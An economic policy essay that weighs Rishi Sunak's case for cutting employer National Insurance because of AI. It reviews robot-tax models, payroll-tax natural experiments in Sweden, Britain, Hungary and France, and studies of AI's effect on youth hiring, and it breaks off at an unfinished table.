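In their model, "robots" are anything that replaces people in routine jobs and makes people in other jobs more productive, which can include software. Robots widen the pay gap between the two groups. A government can help routine workers by taxing low incomes lightly, but higher-paid people could then qualify for the same low taxes by working fewer hours. Taxing robots narrows the gap in hourly pay, which makes cutting hours less attractive and lets the government be more generous to routine workers. The tax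 also reduces production somewhat.

The argument applies while some of the workforce chose routine jobs in the past and can no longer retrain. In the December 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It drops to zero once those workers retire, because younger people can choose other skills. This reasoning fits awkwardly with Sunak's concern for the young, unless AI is also taking the entry-level jobs in which they would acquire those skills.

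The same paper rejects the argument, associated with Bill Gates, that a robot tax should replace the revenue lost when routine jobs disappear. In its model, automation raises output and total tax revenue. Sunak's warning about public revenue would therefore hold only if the gains from AI went largely untaxed, for instance because they went to companies abroad.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar answer without specifying which tasks robots do. Their formula uses income tax rates, total earnings relative to spending on robots, how much people change their work when pay changes, and how much adding robots widens pay gaps. For the last, they used estimates from American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They calculate that the best tax on robots is 4.28%, with a range of about 3.8% to 6.4% under other assumptions. Dizikes (2022), in *Should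 we tax robots?*, an MIT article on the published study, gives a lower range of 1% to 3.7% and quotes Werning describing supporters of a steep robot tax as "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

Even a 4.28% tax would add only about £1,280 to a £30,000 AI subscription, roughly a third of the National Insurance on an equal salary. That rate also depends on robots having widened pay gaps. If AI held down the pay of lawyers and accountants without affecting lower wages, the same formula could produce a subsidy.

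Costinot and Werning also found that, in a simple version of their model, the best tax on machines falls as machines improve, even though inequality rises, because each additional machine does less to widen pay gaps. When income taxes are badly set, a large tax on machines can be the best available response, but reforming income tax brings much bigger gains.

These taxes have a different purpose from the "automation tax" that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, which aims to increase employment when a government cannot fix its other taxes. The automation tax would be 10.15%, apply only to tasks in which people still have an advantage over machines, and raise employment by 1.14%. Katz doubted that a tax authority could identify those tasks, and Zwick predicted that firms would relabel their equipment, creating a boom in work for accountants.

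### Taxes if AI does most of the work

All these models assume that most people still earn their living by working. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider what happens if AI becomes able to do nearly all economically valuable work. Like Sunak, they expect that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though according to the Brookings page for the underlying working paper, Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

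The working paper favours a different replacement from Sunak's. In its first stage, AI displaces human labour and consumption taxes may become the main source of revenue. Governments limit these taxes today partly because they discourage work by reducing what wages can buy. That matters much less if few people have jobs. Governments would also have more reason to tax some goods more heavily than others.

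Korinek and Lockwood distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use to produce something else. This distinction lets them keep the Diamond and Mirrlees principle in a world with far fewer jobs. A household would pay tax on its AI tutor, but a law firm would not pay an extra tax on the system that drafts its contracts.

In a later stage, self-directed AI systems produce most of what the economy makes and also use up a growing share of it, for example by building more computing capacity. Human consumption might then be too small a tax base. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting a forest. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the right tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future.

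Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), thought AI could well change public finance as much as the arrival of modern income tax or VAT did. That prospect strengthens the case for planning a tax system that relies less on wages, but offers less support for abolishing National Insurance now, while wages still provide so much of the revenue.

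## What happened when governments changed payroll taxes

When a payroll tax changes for everybody at once, economists struggle to measure how much of it employers bear, or how strongly employers respond, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. They therefore look for natural experiments, in which a government changes the tax for some workers or firms but not for similar ones. The best ones began before generative AI existed. They show whether employers hire more people when employing them costs less, which Sunak's argument requires, but those employers could not yet use generative AI instead.

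### Sweden's cut for young workers

Sweden normally charges employers a payroll tax of about 31% of a worker's pay, with no tax-free band or ceiling. In July 2007 a new centre-right government cut the rate to 21.3% for workers aged 19 to 25. In January 2009 it cut the rate to 15.5% and extended it to 26-year-olds. Together the cuts made a young worker about 12% cheaper to employ. Abolishing employer National Insurance would cut the cost of employing a British worker on £30,000 by 11% if the salary stayed the same.

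In *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) compared workers young enough to qualify for the tax cut with slightly older ones. Pay did not jump at the age limit, even among new hires, so young workers stayed 12% cheaper to employ. The textbook model predicts instead that employers compete for the cheaper workers until their pay rises to match. Young workers' employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, mostly because firms kept young staff for longer rather than recruiting more.

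Workers did get some of the money, even though pay didn't jump at the age limit. Firms with many young staff received a bigger windfall than similar firms with a moderate number, by about 2.4% of labour costs, and they raised pay for everyone. Even employees too old ever to have qualified saw their pay grow 2.6% more than that of their counterparts at the other firms. Saez and colleagues suggest that firms shared the gain across the whole staff because they avoid paying colleagues differently based on age.

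In 2015 a centre-left government began to remove the cut, worried that it had created too few jobs for the money. The normal rate returned in full in June 2016, and young workers became 14% more expensive. In *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* (2019), the same three economists followed what happened next, using workers aged 35 to 40 as the comparison group. ("Hysteresis" means that an effect outlasts its cause.)

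| Period | Tax on young workers | Extra employment at ages 20 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–13 | Reduced | 2.3 points |
| 2014–15 | Reduced, then partly restored | 4.4 points |
| 2016–18 | Restored | 6.3 points |

The jobs remained after the subsidy ended, possibly because employers had changed their hiring habits. The share of job adverts that set a minimum age fell after the cut began and didn't recover when it ended.

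A more sceptical reading is that something other than the tax cut helped young Swedes into work. If a 12% fall in the cost of employing them created the jobs, a 14% rise would be expected to destroy some, but it destroyed none. Youth employment also swings more than adult employment as the economy weakens and recovers. Saez and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an effect of 3 to 3.5 points in the last three years of the cut, and the effect then held steady after repeal instead of growing. Their adjustment relies on how young people fared between 1993 and 2006, a period with no recession quite like that of 2008 and 2009.

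If the persistence is real, a payroll tax rise in Britain might do little immediate damage where firms are already used to hiring young people. But a few years of weak recruitment might create habits that a later tax cut would be slow to change.

### Britain's exemption for under-21s

Britain has run a smaller version of the Swedish experiment since April 2015, when its exemption for under-21s began. HMRC's *Evaluation of employer National Insurance contributions reliefs for employees under 21* surveyed 552 employers that had claimed this relief or the similar one for apprentices, and 500 that could have claimed but hadn't. It also analysed payroll records and the official Labour Force Survey.

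The statistical results look a lot like Sweden's. According to HMRC (2023), the employment rate of under-21s rose by 2 to 3 percentage points compared with people just above the age limit, with little effect on pay. But 89% of employers claiming the relief for under-21s said they would have hired the same people without it. Only 44% of claimants knew they were claiming it, because payroll software or an accountant usually handled it. Employers also told interviewers that they were reluctant to base hiring on age, which they thought might break employment law.

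An earlier HMRC survey of 907 employers had a similar result. *Universities UK* (2026), an analysis by the tax think tank Tax Policy Associates, reports that only 2% of the firms that had taken on more under-21s mentioned the relief as a reason. Employers had no obvious motive to play down a tax break they were receiving, so these answers deserve some weight.

Employment can rise by 2 points even if nearly every employer ignores a tax cut, because a few extra jobs are enough to produce that gain. But the British effect is suspiciously large. Under the rules before April 2025, the exemption reduced the cost of a worker on £17,000, roughly the average for employees aged 18 to 21, by about 6%. Sweden needed a cut twice as large to get the same result in the policy's early years. The British minimum wage has also varied with age, which gives employers another reason to favour workers below an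 age threshold. HMRC advised caution about crediting the whole increase to the exemption, and the true effect may well be smaller.

### Which firms hire and which raise pay

In 2013 Hungary cut employers' contributions by a flat 14,500 forints a month, then about $66, for each private-sector employee over 55, and introduced a cut for under-25s at the same time. *Firm Heterogeneity and the Impact of Payroll Taxes* (Bíró, Branyiczki and colleagues, 2022) compared men just over 55 with men just under 55. It left women out of the main analysis because a separate reform had changed when women could retire, though the results for women were similar.

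The payroll tax cut lowered the cost of employing an average older worker by 5.3%, and employment rose by 1.6%. Each 1% cut in labour costs therefore produced about 0.3% more jobs. Firms that hired more older workers did not hire fewer people of other ages, which suggests that most of the jobs were additional. Workers received about 22% of the tax cut in higher pay, and employers kept the rest.

Those averages combine two very different responses. Low-productivity firms hired more people but didn't raise pay, while high-productivity firms hired nobody extra and passed about 60% of the saving to their staff. Bíró and colleagues explain the difference by where firms find their workers. Less productive firms tend to recruit unemployed people, who have little bargaining power. More productive firms often recruit from competitors, and people who already have jobs can hold out for a share of the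 tax cut.

The study *Regional payroll tax cuts and individual wages* found something similar after a reform in Norway. About 30% of the saving went into pay on average, and 40% to 50% at high-productivity firms. The average share grew over the first three years, as theory predicts when wages adjust slowly.

The law firm Lewis Silkin cited the Hungarian research in its case for cutting employer National Insurance. It appears to have used the version Prinz presented at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), *The Impact of Payroll Tax Subsidies* (2021). The research is better evidence for cutting the tax on a warehouse or a café than on a City law firm. Law and accountancy, two of the fields Sunak named on Newsnight, include many productive firms that compete hard for staff. If they behaved like the productive Hungarian firms, abolishing the tax would raise their employees' pay but leave the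 number of jobs roughly unchanged.

The contrast may be weaker for young workers. Hungary's payroll tax cut for under-25s raised their employment with little effect on their pay, and the gap between the two groups of firms was smaller. Most young people come from unemployment or temporary work, so they have little bargaining power wherever they apply. A graduate without a competing offer is in a similar position.

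### What each extra job costs

A payroll tax cut is expensive because it applies to every eligible worker, including those firms would have employed anyway. Economists call this waste deadweight. Tax Policy Associates report that a second study of the Swedish reform, by Johan Egebark and Niklas Kaunitz, put the cost of each extra job at more than four times the cost of hiring a worker at the average wage. The study's data ended in 2011, before the larger effects appeared. If counting those later effects halved the cost, each job would still cost about twice as much as hiring someone directly.

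France used a much cheaper method during the financial crisis. On 4 December 2008 it announced that very small firms would pay lower social contributions, or none, on low-wage workers hired from that day until the end of 2009. This cut the cost of a full-time worker on the minimum wage by 12%, and the saving fell to zero at 1.6 times the minimum wage. Only firms with fewer than 10 employees qualified, and the government measured their size over the months before the announcement so that firms could not cut staff to qualify.

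*The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2017) compared firms just under the size limit for the hiring credit with firms of 10 to 14 employees. Over the following year, the credit added 0.8 percentage points to employment growth in the smaller firms. The extra jobs were low-wage, as intended, and began to appear within about three months. Wages didn't change, and firms didn't lay off existing staff to hire subsidised replacements. Each extra job cost the government about a quarter of the average annual wage, or close to nothing after savings on benefits.

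The French scheme was cheap because firms didn't expect it, it was temporary, and it covered jobs whose wages could hardly change. Using a model fitted to the French data, Cahuc and colleagues calculated that a permanent credit for new hires would cost about four times as much per job. If the credit covered the whole economy and wages could adjust, the cost would roughly double again, because employers competing for the same workers would bid up their pay. Abolishing National Insurance over time would be permanent, expected and universal, and would also cover existing staff.

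Subsidies paid only for new hires can be poor value too. Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues (2026) reviewed similar schemes in *Take a chance on me* for the Resolution Foundation, a living-standards think tank. Between 2012 and 2015, Britain's Youth Contract paid employers up to £2,275 for taking on young people who had been on unemployment benefit for at least six months. About 76% of the payments went to employers who said the job would have existed anyway. The figure was 96% for an American tax credit aimed at benefit recipients and the long-term unemployed. A German scheme kept it to 20% to 30% by making employers repay part of the subsidy if they soon dismissed the worker.

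### Why the Austrian result doesn't scale

The figures that seem to support abolition most strongly come from Austria. The law firm Lewis Silkin cites work that the OECD highlighted in 2009, in which a cut in employers' contributions for the lowest-paid 20% of workers raised employment by 0.4% and GDP by 0.3%. The firm reasons that a cut for all workers would raise both further.

The Austrian figures come from a model, not a count of jobs after a real tax cut, so they depend on its assumptions about how employers and workers respond. Multiplying them by five, to extend the cut from a fifth of workers to all of them, would give 2% more employment and 1.5% more GDP, but that assumes a tax cut for a consultant creates as many jobs as one for a cleaner. The consultant is much less likely to be out of work without the cut, and much more likely to receive the saving as higher pay.

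The cost doesn't scale by five either. A British employer owes £1,500 in National Insurance on a salary of £15,000 and £8,250 on one of £60,000, so most of the money in a universal cut would go to jobs where it has the least effect on employment. The government would also have to replace the revenue by raising other taxes, which could reduce employment. Lewis Silkin does recognise the problem of scale, estimating that even 1% more GDP would bring in only about £10bn in tax, compared with about £108bn a year from employer National Insurance.

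British forecasts imply a much smaller effect. According to Tax Policy Associates, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, expected the £25bn rise in employer National Insurance announced in 2024 to reduce the economy's potential output by about 0.1%. Scaling that up to the full £108bn gives about 0.4%, barely a quarter of the Austrian extrapolation. This calculation is just as crude as the Austrian one, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the estimate used.

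### Britain's tax rise in April 2025

The OBR expected firms to recover about three quarters of the cost of the 2025 rise through lower real wages from 2026–27, partly by holding back pay rises and partly by charging higher prices. It first predicted a loss of 50,000 jobs and later said the effect would be larger, according to *100,000 jobs lost since April cost increases* (2025), a statement by UKHospitality, the hospitality industry's trade body.

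Other forecasters disagreed mainly about how firms would cover the cost of the tax increase. City AM's *Employer national insurance raid could lead to 130,000 jobs being slashed* reported a Bloomberg Economics estimate that up to 130,000 jobs would be lost if firms responded mostly by cutting staff. Bloomberg's analysts thought firms were more likely to spread the cost across wages, prices and profits, which would raise unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points.

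Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025) records a Treasury minister's answer that the number of employees on payrolls fell by 33,000 in April, after the rise, to 30.3 million. The Office for National Statistics first estimated a further fall of 109,000 in May, but later revised it to about 25,000. UKHospitality had treated the first estimate as proof that the tax had done more damage than the OBR predicted. Early payroll figures are incomplete, and even complete figures would not separate the effect of the tax from everything else that happened that spring.

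The biggest of those other events was a rise in the minimum wage on 1 April, five days before the tax changed. IFS's *Combined impact of minimum wage and tax increases may reduce opportunities* (2025) gives the new rates as £12.21 an hour for workers aged 21 and over, up 6.7%, and £10 for those aged 18 to 20, up 16.3%. For someone over 21 working 37.5 hours a week on the minimum, the two changes raised the employer's annual costs by about £2,500, or 10%. About £1,710 of that came from the higher wage and about £790 from the new tax rules.

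Comparing under-21s, who are exempt from employer National Insurance, with older workers would normally help separate the effect of the tax rise from that of the minimum wage rise. This didn't work in April 2025 because the minimum wage rose much more for 20-year-olds. The cost of employing a 20-year-old on the minimum wage went up by 16%, more than for somebody over 21, even though the tax rise didn't apply to them. If firms then hired fewer 20-year-olds, that would be weak evidence about the effect of National Insurance.

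The effect is also hard to measure because Reeves announced the tax rise more than five months before it began, and firms started adjusting before then. The Institute for Employment Studies' *The unintended consequences of good intentions* found that job adverts responded more strongly to the autumn announcements than to the changes themselves. In Decision Maker Panel's *The expected impact of changes in NICs on UK firms* (2025), a regular survey of British firms, expected employment growth also fell early, from 1.1% just before the Budget to 0.1% by March. Comparing March with May 2025 would therefore miss much of the effect, while comparing with the previous summer would also capture everything else that weakened the economy.

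Oxford Economics' *Employment nowcast suggests limited impact from NICs rise* (2025), published seven weeks after the minimum wage rise, found no evidence that either the minimum wage rise or the NICs rise had caused large-scale job losses. Firms seemed to be keeping staff and recruiting less. That would hurt young people more than the total job figures show, since they are the ones looking for a first job.

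The Resolution Foundation's *Minimum wage, maximum pressure* (2025) forecast that the tax and the minimum wage would together reduce jobs by 85,000, though the think tank's online summary gives 80,000. Cominetti and colleagues later estimated that about 7,000 more under-25s would have been in work in 2025–26 if the government had not lowered the secondary threshold for that age group. The figure is so low partly because the tax doesn't apply to most under-21s. It comes from a model and leaves out the rise in the rate, so it doesn't establish the effect of the whole package.

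Payroll records do show that young people's employment problems began before the tax increase. IFS's *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026) reports that the share of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET) rose from 10.8% in 2022 to 12.8% at the end of 2025, and most of that period came before the increase. Youth employment fell most among the youngest and the oldest in the age group. Employers pay no National Insurance on the youngest, so the increase can't have made them more expensive to hire, although a pub paying more tax on its older staff might employ fewer people of every age. IFS could not say with confidence whether the minimum wage had a sizeable effect either.

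Nobody appears to have published an estimate from payroll data that isolates the effect of the April 2025 tax rise on jobs. The larger Employment Allowance may offer a way to estimate this, since it fully covered the increase for some very small firms but not for slightly larger ones. These firms would be an unusual sample, though, because only 8% of low-paid workers have an employer whose tax increase the allowance cancelled out, according to the Resolution Foundation.

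### Does dearer labour make firms automate?

Some economists saw the 2025 rise as a chance to encourage the automation that Sunak worries about. Tomlinson and Bailey (2025), in *UK businesses face a big tax hike*, argued that cheap labour had let British firms put off investment for years, and that higher employment costs might push them to buy better technology. Their examples were AI that writes care plans and software that predicts how much food a hotel should order. This is a prediction, and they did not measure whether firms were doing it.

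The closest evidence comes from studies of minimum wages. In *People Versus Machines* (2018), Grace Lordan and David Neumark used American data from 1980 to 2015 to study jobs made up largely of routine tasks, which are easier to automate. When the minimum wage rose, low-skilled workers held a smaller share of these jobs, and those already in them were more likely to end up out of work. The data didn't track machines, so Lordan and Neumark inferred automation from the pattern of job losses. Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang provided more direct evidence in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China* (2021), finding that manufacturers were more likely to adopt robots after the local minimum wage rose.

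Both results support the idea that firms automate when workers become more expensive. But a minimum wage gives firms a stronger incentive to automate than a payroll tax does, because employers can recover part of the tax by paying workers less. The studies also concern routine work and factory robots, so their findings may not apply to a law firm deciding whether to recruit trainees.

Evidence from payroll taxes is less favorable to Sunak's argument. A payroll tax affects a firm's investment in equipment in two ways. It makes machines cheaper relative to workers, which encourages the firm to buy more machines. It also raises the firm's total costs, so the firm may stay smaller and need less of everything, including machines. If the first effect were stronger, a payroll tax cut would lead firms to invest less in machines.

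The opposite happened in Sweden. The firms that gained most from the youth tax cut took on more staff and increased their capital, which includes buildings, equipment and anything that automates work. Growth seemed strongest in firms that had trouble borrowing, so some of them may have spent the extra cash on expansion they couldn't otherwise afford. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* examines a payroll tax that jumped when a firm passed a certain size. The tax reduced both employment and capital in the affected firms by 10%, so capital per worker stayed about the same. If firms had been replacing people with machines to avoid the tax, capital should have fallen less than employment.

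On this evidence, cutting National Insurance might increase both hiring and firms' use of AI, both of which Sunak wants. But capital is a poor measure of AI use. It includes delivery vans as well as robots, and it usually excludes AI subscriptions because firms record them as running costs, so a company could replace half its paralegals with rented software without changing its measured capital.

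No published study appears to measure whether payroll taxes affect how much firms use AI. Researchers could test this in Britain by comparing AI spending at firms just above and just below the point where the Employment Allowance runs out, since only those above it would pay the full tax on their next hire.

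## What hiring data show about AI and young workers

In Britain, 16.4% of people aged 16 to 24 who wanted work were unemployed in the three months to July 2026, up from about 10% in 2022 (Alencar, 2026, *Minister denies Labour's tax hikes behind youth unemployment*). The rate has changed little this year. Elton (2026), in *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work?*, reported 16.1% in February. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026) put unemployment for all ages at 4.9%.

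Unlike the unemployment rate, the count of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET) excludes students looking for part-time jobs and includes people who have stopped looking for work. EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026) reports that 12.7% of the age group were NEET between July and September. The total was 22,000 lower than in the previous quarter but 17,000 higher than a year before. Elizabeth Gerard of the Learning and Work Institute, quoted in Xinhua's *Nearly 1 mln young Britons not in education, employment or training* (2026), says more than half of young people who are NEET are neither seeking nor available for work. Making young people cheaper to employ would help this group less than those already applying for jobs.

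Vacancies fell from 1.3 million in the three months to May 2022 to 0.7 million three years later, according to McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive*. They were still falling in November 2026 (Vigar, 2026, *Labour Market Briefing*). But spring 2022 was the peak of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Employers had roughly 0.8 million vacancies in 2019, so most of the fall reversed that boom.

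These totals can't show how much of the problem AI has caused. They also miss one kind of harm, because a graduate who wanted to be a paralegal but works in a café counts as employed. Most researchers therefore compare jobs AI could do with jobs it couldn't, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The Anthropic study

City AM's report on Sunak's column cited an American study by Anthropic, one of the AI companies Sunak advises. The company has an interest in showing both that its product is useful at work and that it doesn't cause mass unemployment.

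Anthropic's measure of AI exposure starts from an official list of the tasks in about 800 American occupations. A task counts towards an occupation's score if a language model could make it at least twice as fast and people already use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude does by itself count in full, and tasks where it helps a person count half. Anthropic then averages the task scores, weighted by how much time workers spend on each task. Computer programmers score 75% and data entry clerks 67%. The 30% of American workers in occupations that score zero include cooks and bartenders.

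People use AI for far less work than it could do in theory. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of the work, but use of Claude covered only 33%. The measure counts only use of Claude, so it may miss jobs in which people mostly use other systems.

Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, a large monthly government survey, to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers whose exposure score was zero. After ChatGPT's release, unemployment rose very slightly more among the exposed workers, a difference that could easily be chance. The method could detect a gap of about one percentage point but could miss a smaller one. It would have detected a severe white-collar recession in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3% to 6%.

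Unemployment was also flat among young workers in exposed occupations. But the survey records no occupation for school and college leavers who have never had a job, so Anthropic also counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. They entered exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. From 2024 the monthly rate was about half a percentage point lower, or five fewer starts a month for every 1,000 young workers. Entry into occupations with no exposure stayed at about 2% a month.

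City AM left out Anthropic's warning that the 14% fall was "just barely" statistically significant. It also said hiring had slowed "particularly" among younger workers, but Anthropic found no fall among workers over 25. Some of the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to college. People also make mistakes when they describe their jobs in surveys, so the data can show job moves that never happened or miss real ones.

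### British firms with exposed workforces

The best-known British study found a clearer effect. Vickers reports in the PoliticsHome article *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that after ChatGPT's release, firms with highly exposed workforces cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%. They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. Adverts fell most sharply for technical staff such as software engineers and data analysts, and rose slightly for sales representatives and other customer-facing staff.

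In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, analysed millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do in half the time, then averaged the scores of everyone working at a firm, as he explained in an interview, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026). A law firm would score high and a building firm low, even if the law firm had never bought any AI.

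Klein Teeselink compared how high-scoring and low-scoring firms changed after November 2022. The 4.5% is therefore a gap between the two groups, and an exposed firm could contribute to it by growing more slowly than the others. The two groups had changed in similar ways before ChatGPT, which makes it more likely that something new caused the gap. It appeared almost entirely in high-wage industries and occupations, which fits Sunak's concern about law and accountancy better than it fits the troubles of shops and pubs.

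Klein Teeselink doesn't think his results settle whether AI is replacing people. He told Singh that firms may have cut recruitment because they were unsure how many staff they would need in a few years. A law firm might take on fewer trainees for that reason before AI could do any of their work. A payroll tax would still make it more expensive to hire a trainee the firm might later regret taking on, even though the firm wouldn't be choosing between a £33,750 worker and a £30,000 AI system, as in the earlier example.

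The timing adds to the doubt. In the December 2025 version of the paper, a standard increase in an occupation's exposure to AI went with 3.9% fewer job adverts. The fall became statistically clear in mid-2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and then deepened. But adverts returned to their original level after about 20 months. AI improved greatly over that period, so if it had been replacing recruits, adverts should have kept falling. If the 20 months run from ChatGPT's release, the recovery came in mid-2024, around the time the Bank of England began to cut interest rates.

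A larger study by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey covers job adverts in 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks. No British tax could explain a fall across so many countries, but interest rates rose in most of them at about the same time.

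The 39-country study also suggests that AI can affect two equally exposed jobs very differently. If it takes over the hard parts of a job, more people can do what remains, and pay tends to fall. Pay tends to rise if AI takes over the easy parts, because the job then demands more expertise. Losing the easy parts is a problem for school leavers and graduates even when it is good for the profession, because employers have traditionally given that work to beginners.

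Another British study, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), estimated that there were 5.5% fewer job adverts in the second quarter of 2025 than there would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. Employers began paying the higher National Insurance that quarter, and the Institute for the Future of Work warned that the study didn't adjust for changes to the tax.

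### The government's assessment

The UK government's new AI and the Future of Work Unit reviewed this research in January 2026. Its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) concluded that hiring was falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but that nobody had established whether AI was the cause. It cited McKinsey figures showing that British job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations and 21% in less exposed ones between 2022 and 2025. If adverts in the highly exposed occupations had also fallen by only 21%, more than half of the 38% fall would still have happened.

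The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024. AI seems a likely cause, since programming is among the occupations most exposed to it. But AI can do little of the work in hospitality, which accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

Exposure is also a poor guide to whether a firm has bought any AI. By mid-2025 only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and in the firms that had adopted it, fewer than a third of employees used it. These figures are old, but they cover most of the period in which British researchers have looked for an effect. If about four in five firms neither used AI nor planned to, many of the cuts in exposed occupations must have had other causes, unless firms were cutting in anticipation of AI.

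AI may still affect Britain more than most countries. The assessment cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks AI could perform or improve, compared with about 60% in the United States. AI seems more likely to help than to replace roughly half of these British workers.

In UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a minister answering a question on 30 November about graduate and entry-level jobs said the government was monitoring AI's impact and cited its extra £23 million for the AI Economics Institute. He gave no figures for either kind of job.

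### American payroll records

The strongest evidence of an AI effect on young workers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), a gap that did not appear among older workers.

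Sunak cited an earlier version of this study. His 16% figure was the fall in the number of young people employed in exposed jobs relative to those in less exposed jobs, though HRD described it as a decline in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues looked at recruits and leavers separately and found that the fall comes mainly from weaker hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave since 2022.

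The 16% and 19% figures are not the shares of young Americans in these jobs who lost them to AI. Exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 at the start, so an 11% fall in those occupations reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, and total employment fell only 1.9%. Some of that growth may come from young people who took other jobs because they couldn't find exposed ones. The 19% gap would count each of them twice, as a loss in exposed occupations and a gain in the others.

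The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask AI to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced staff, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. This distinction relies on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude, so this part of the study isn't independent of Anthropic. The study's main result uses a different measure of exposure to AI and employment data from a separate source.

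Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. This table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms that ADP's records cover from 2018.

| Differences adjusted for | Shortfall at ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
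| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Young graduates may face a weak job market for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation.

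The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. Trends in exposed occupations already differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The three economists present their results as early warning signs and say they haven't measured what AI caused.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied firms that had adopted AI instead of jobs it might affect. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted an American job advert for someone to build generative AI into its work, and combined this with the career histories of more than 60 million workers. They found that after adoption, junior employment fell sharply compared with firms that hadn't adopted AI, while senior employment barely changed. Slower hiring again explained the fall.

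Measuring adoption directly addresses the objection that exposure to AI doesn't show that a firm uses it, but firms choose when to adopt AI. A company that has already decided to employ fewer junior workers has more reason to hire someone to set up the software, so the decision to employ fewer juniors could come before adoption.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Research from the Nordic countries, by contrast, has found no clear effect on jobs or pay. *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* used records of every wage earner in Finland and found no statistically significant difference in employment or pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, according to the UK government's assessment, workplaces that adopted AI created and cut jobs at the same rate as before, and even people who used AI intensively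 every day saw no measurable change in their earnings or hours.

These records cover the population far better than LinkedIn profiles or one payroll company's clients. But the Finnish data stop in late 2024, before AI agents were in common use, and the American gap has widened since then. By the simple measure, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. An average for a whole workforce can also hide a problem among its youngest members. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, where total employment in the most exposed occupations also grew, by about 4%.

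*Generative AI*, a French study published in October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. But firms that reported heavy use of AI employed about as many people in total as other firms, partly because fewer permanent contracts were ending. A firm can hire fewer young people without shrinking if its existing staff stay longer.

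Goldman Sachs similarly found that AI had affected employment in a fairly narrow group of industries and workers, according to City AM's August 2026 article *Goldman: Junior white-collar workers squeezed hardest by AI hiring slump*. The bank did not blame AI for Britain's wider slowdown, although Britain was among the rich countries leading in adoption of the technology.

I think AI is probably already reducing the hiring of young people in some professional and technical jobs. Studies using payrolls, surveys, job adverts and career histories find the shortfall at the same ages and mostly trace it to weaker hiring. Separate flaws in their data are unlikely to explain that agreement. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the British evidence is thinner than the American.

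### Which rival causes the comparisons rule out

At least four recent changes could have weakened youth hiring in Britain even without AI. Interest rates rose sharply from late 2021, the post-pandemic hiring boom ended, the minimum wage went up repeatedly, and employer National Insurance increased in April 2025.

Comparing exposed with less exposed jobs removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally. For example, a fall in consumer spending that cut recruitment by 10% everywhere would create no gap between them. The comparison is misleading when another change hits one group harder. Of the four changes, some hit exposed jobs harder and others hit less exposed jobs harder.

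| Change | Jobs it affects most | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
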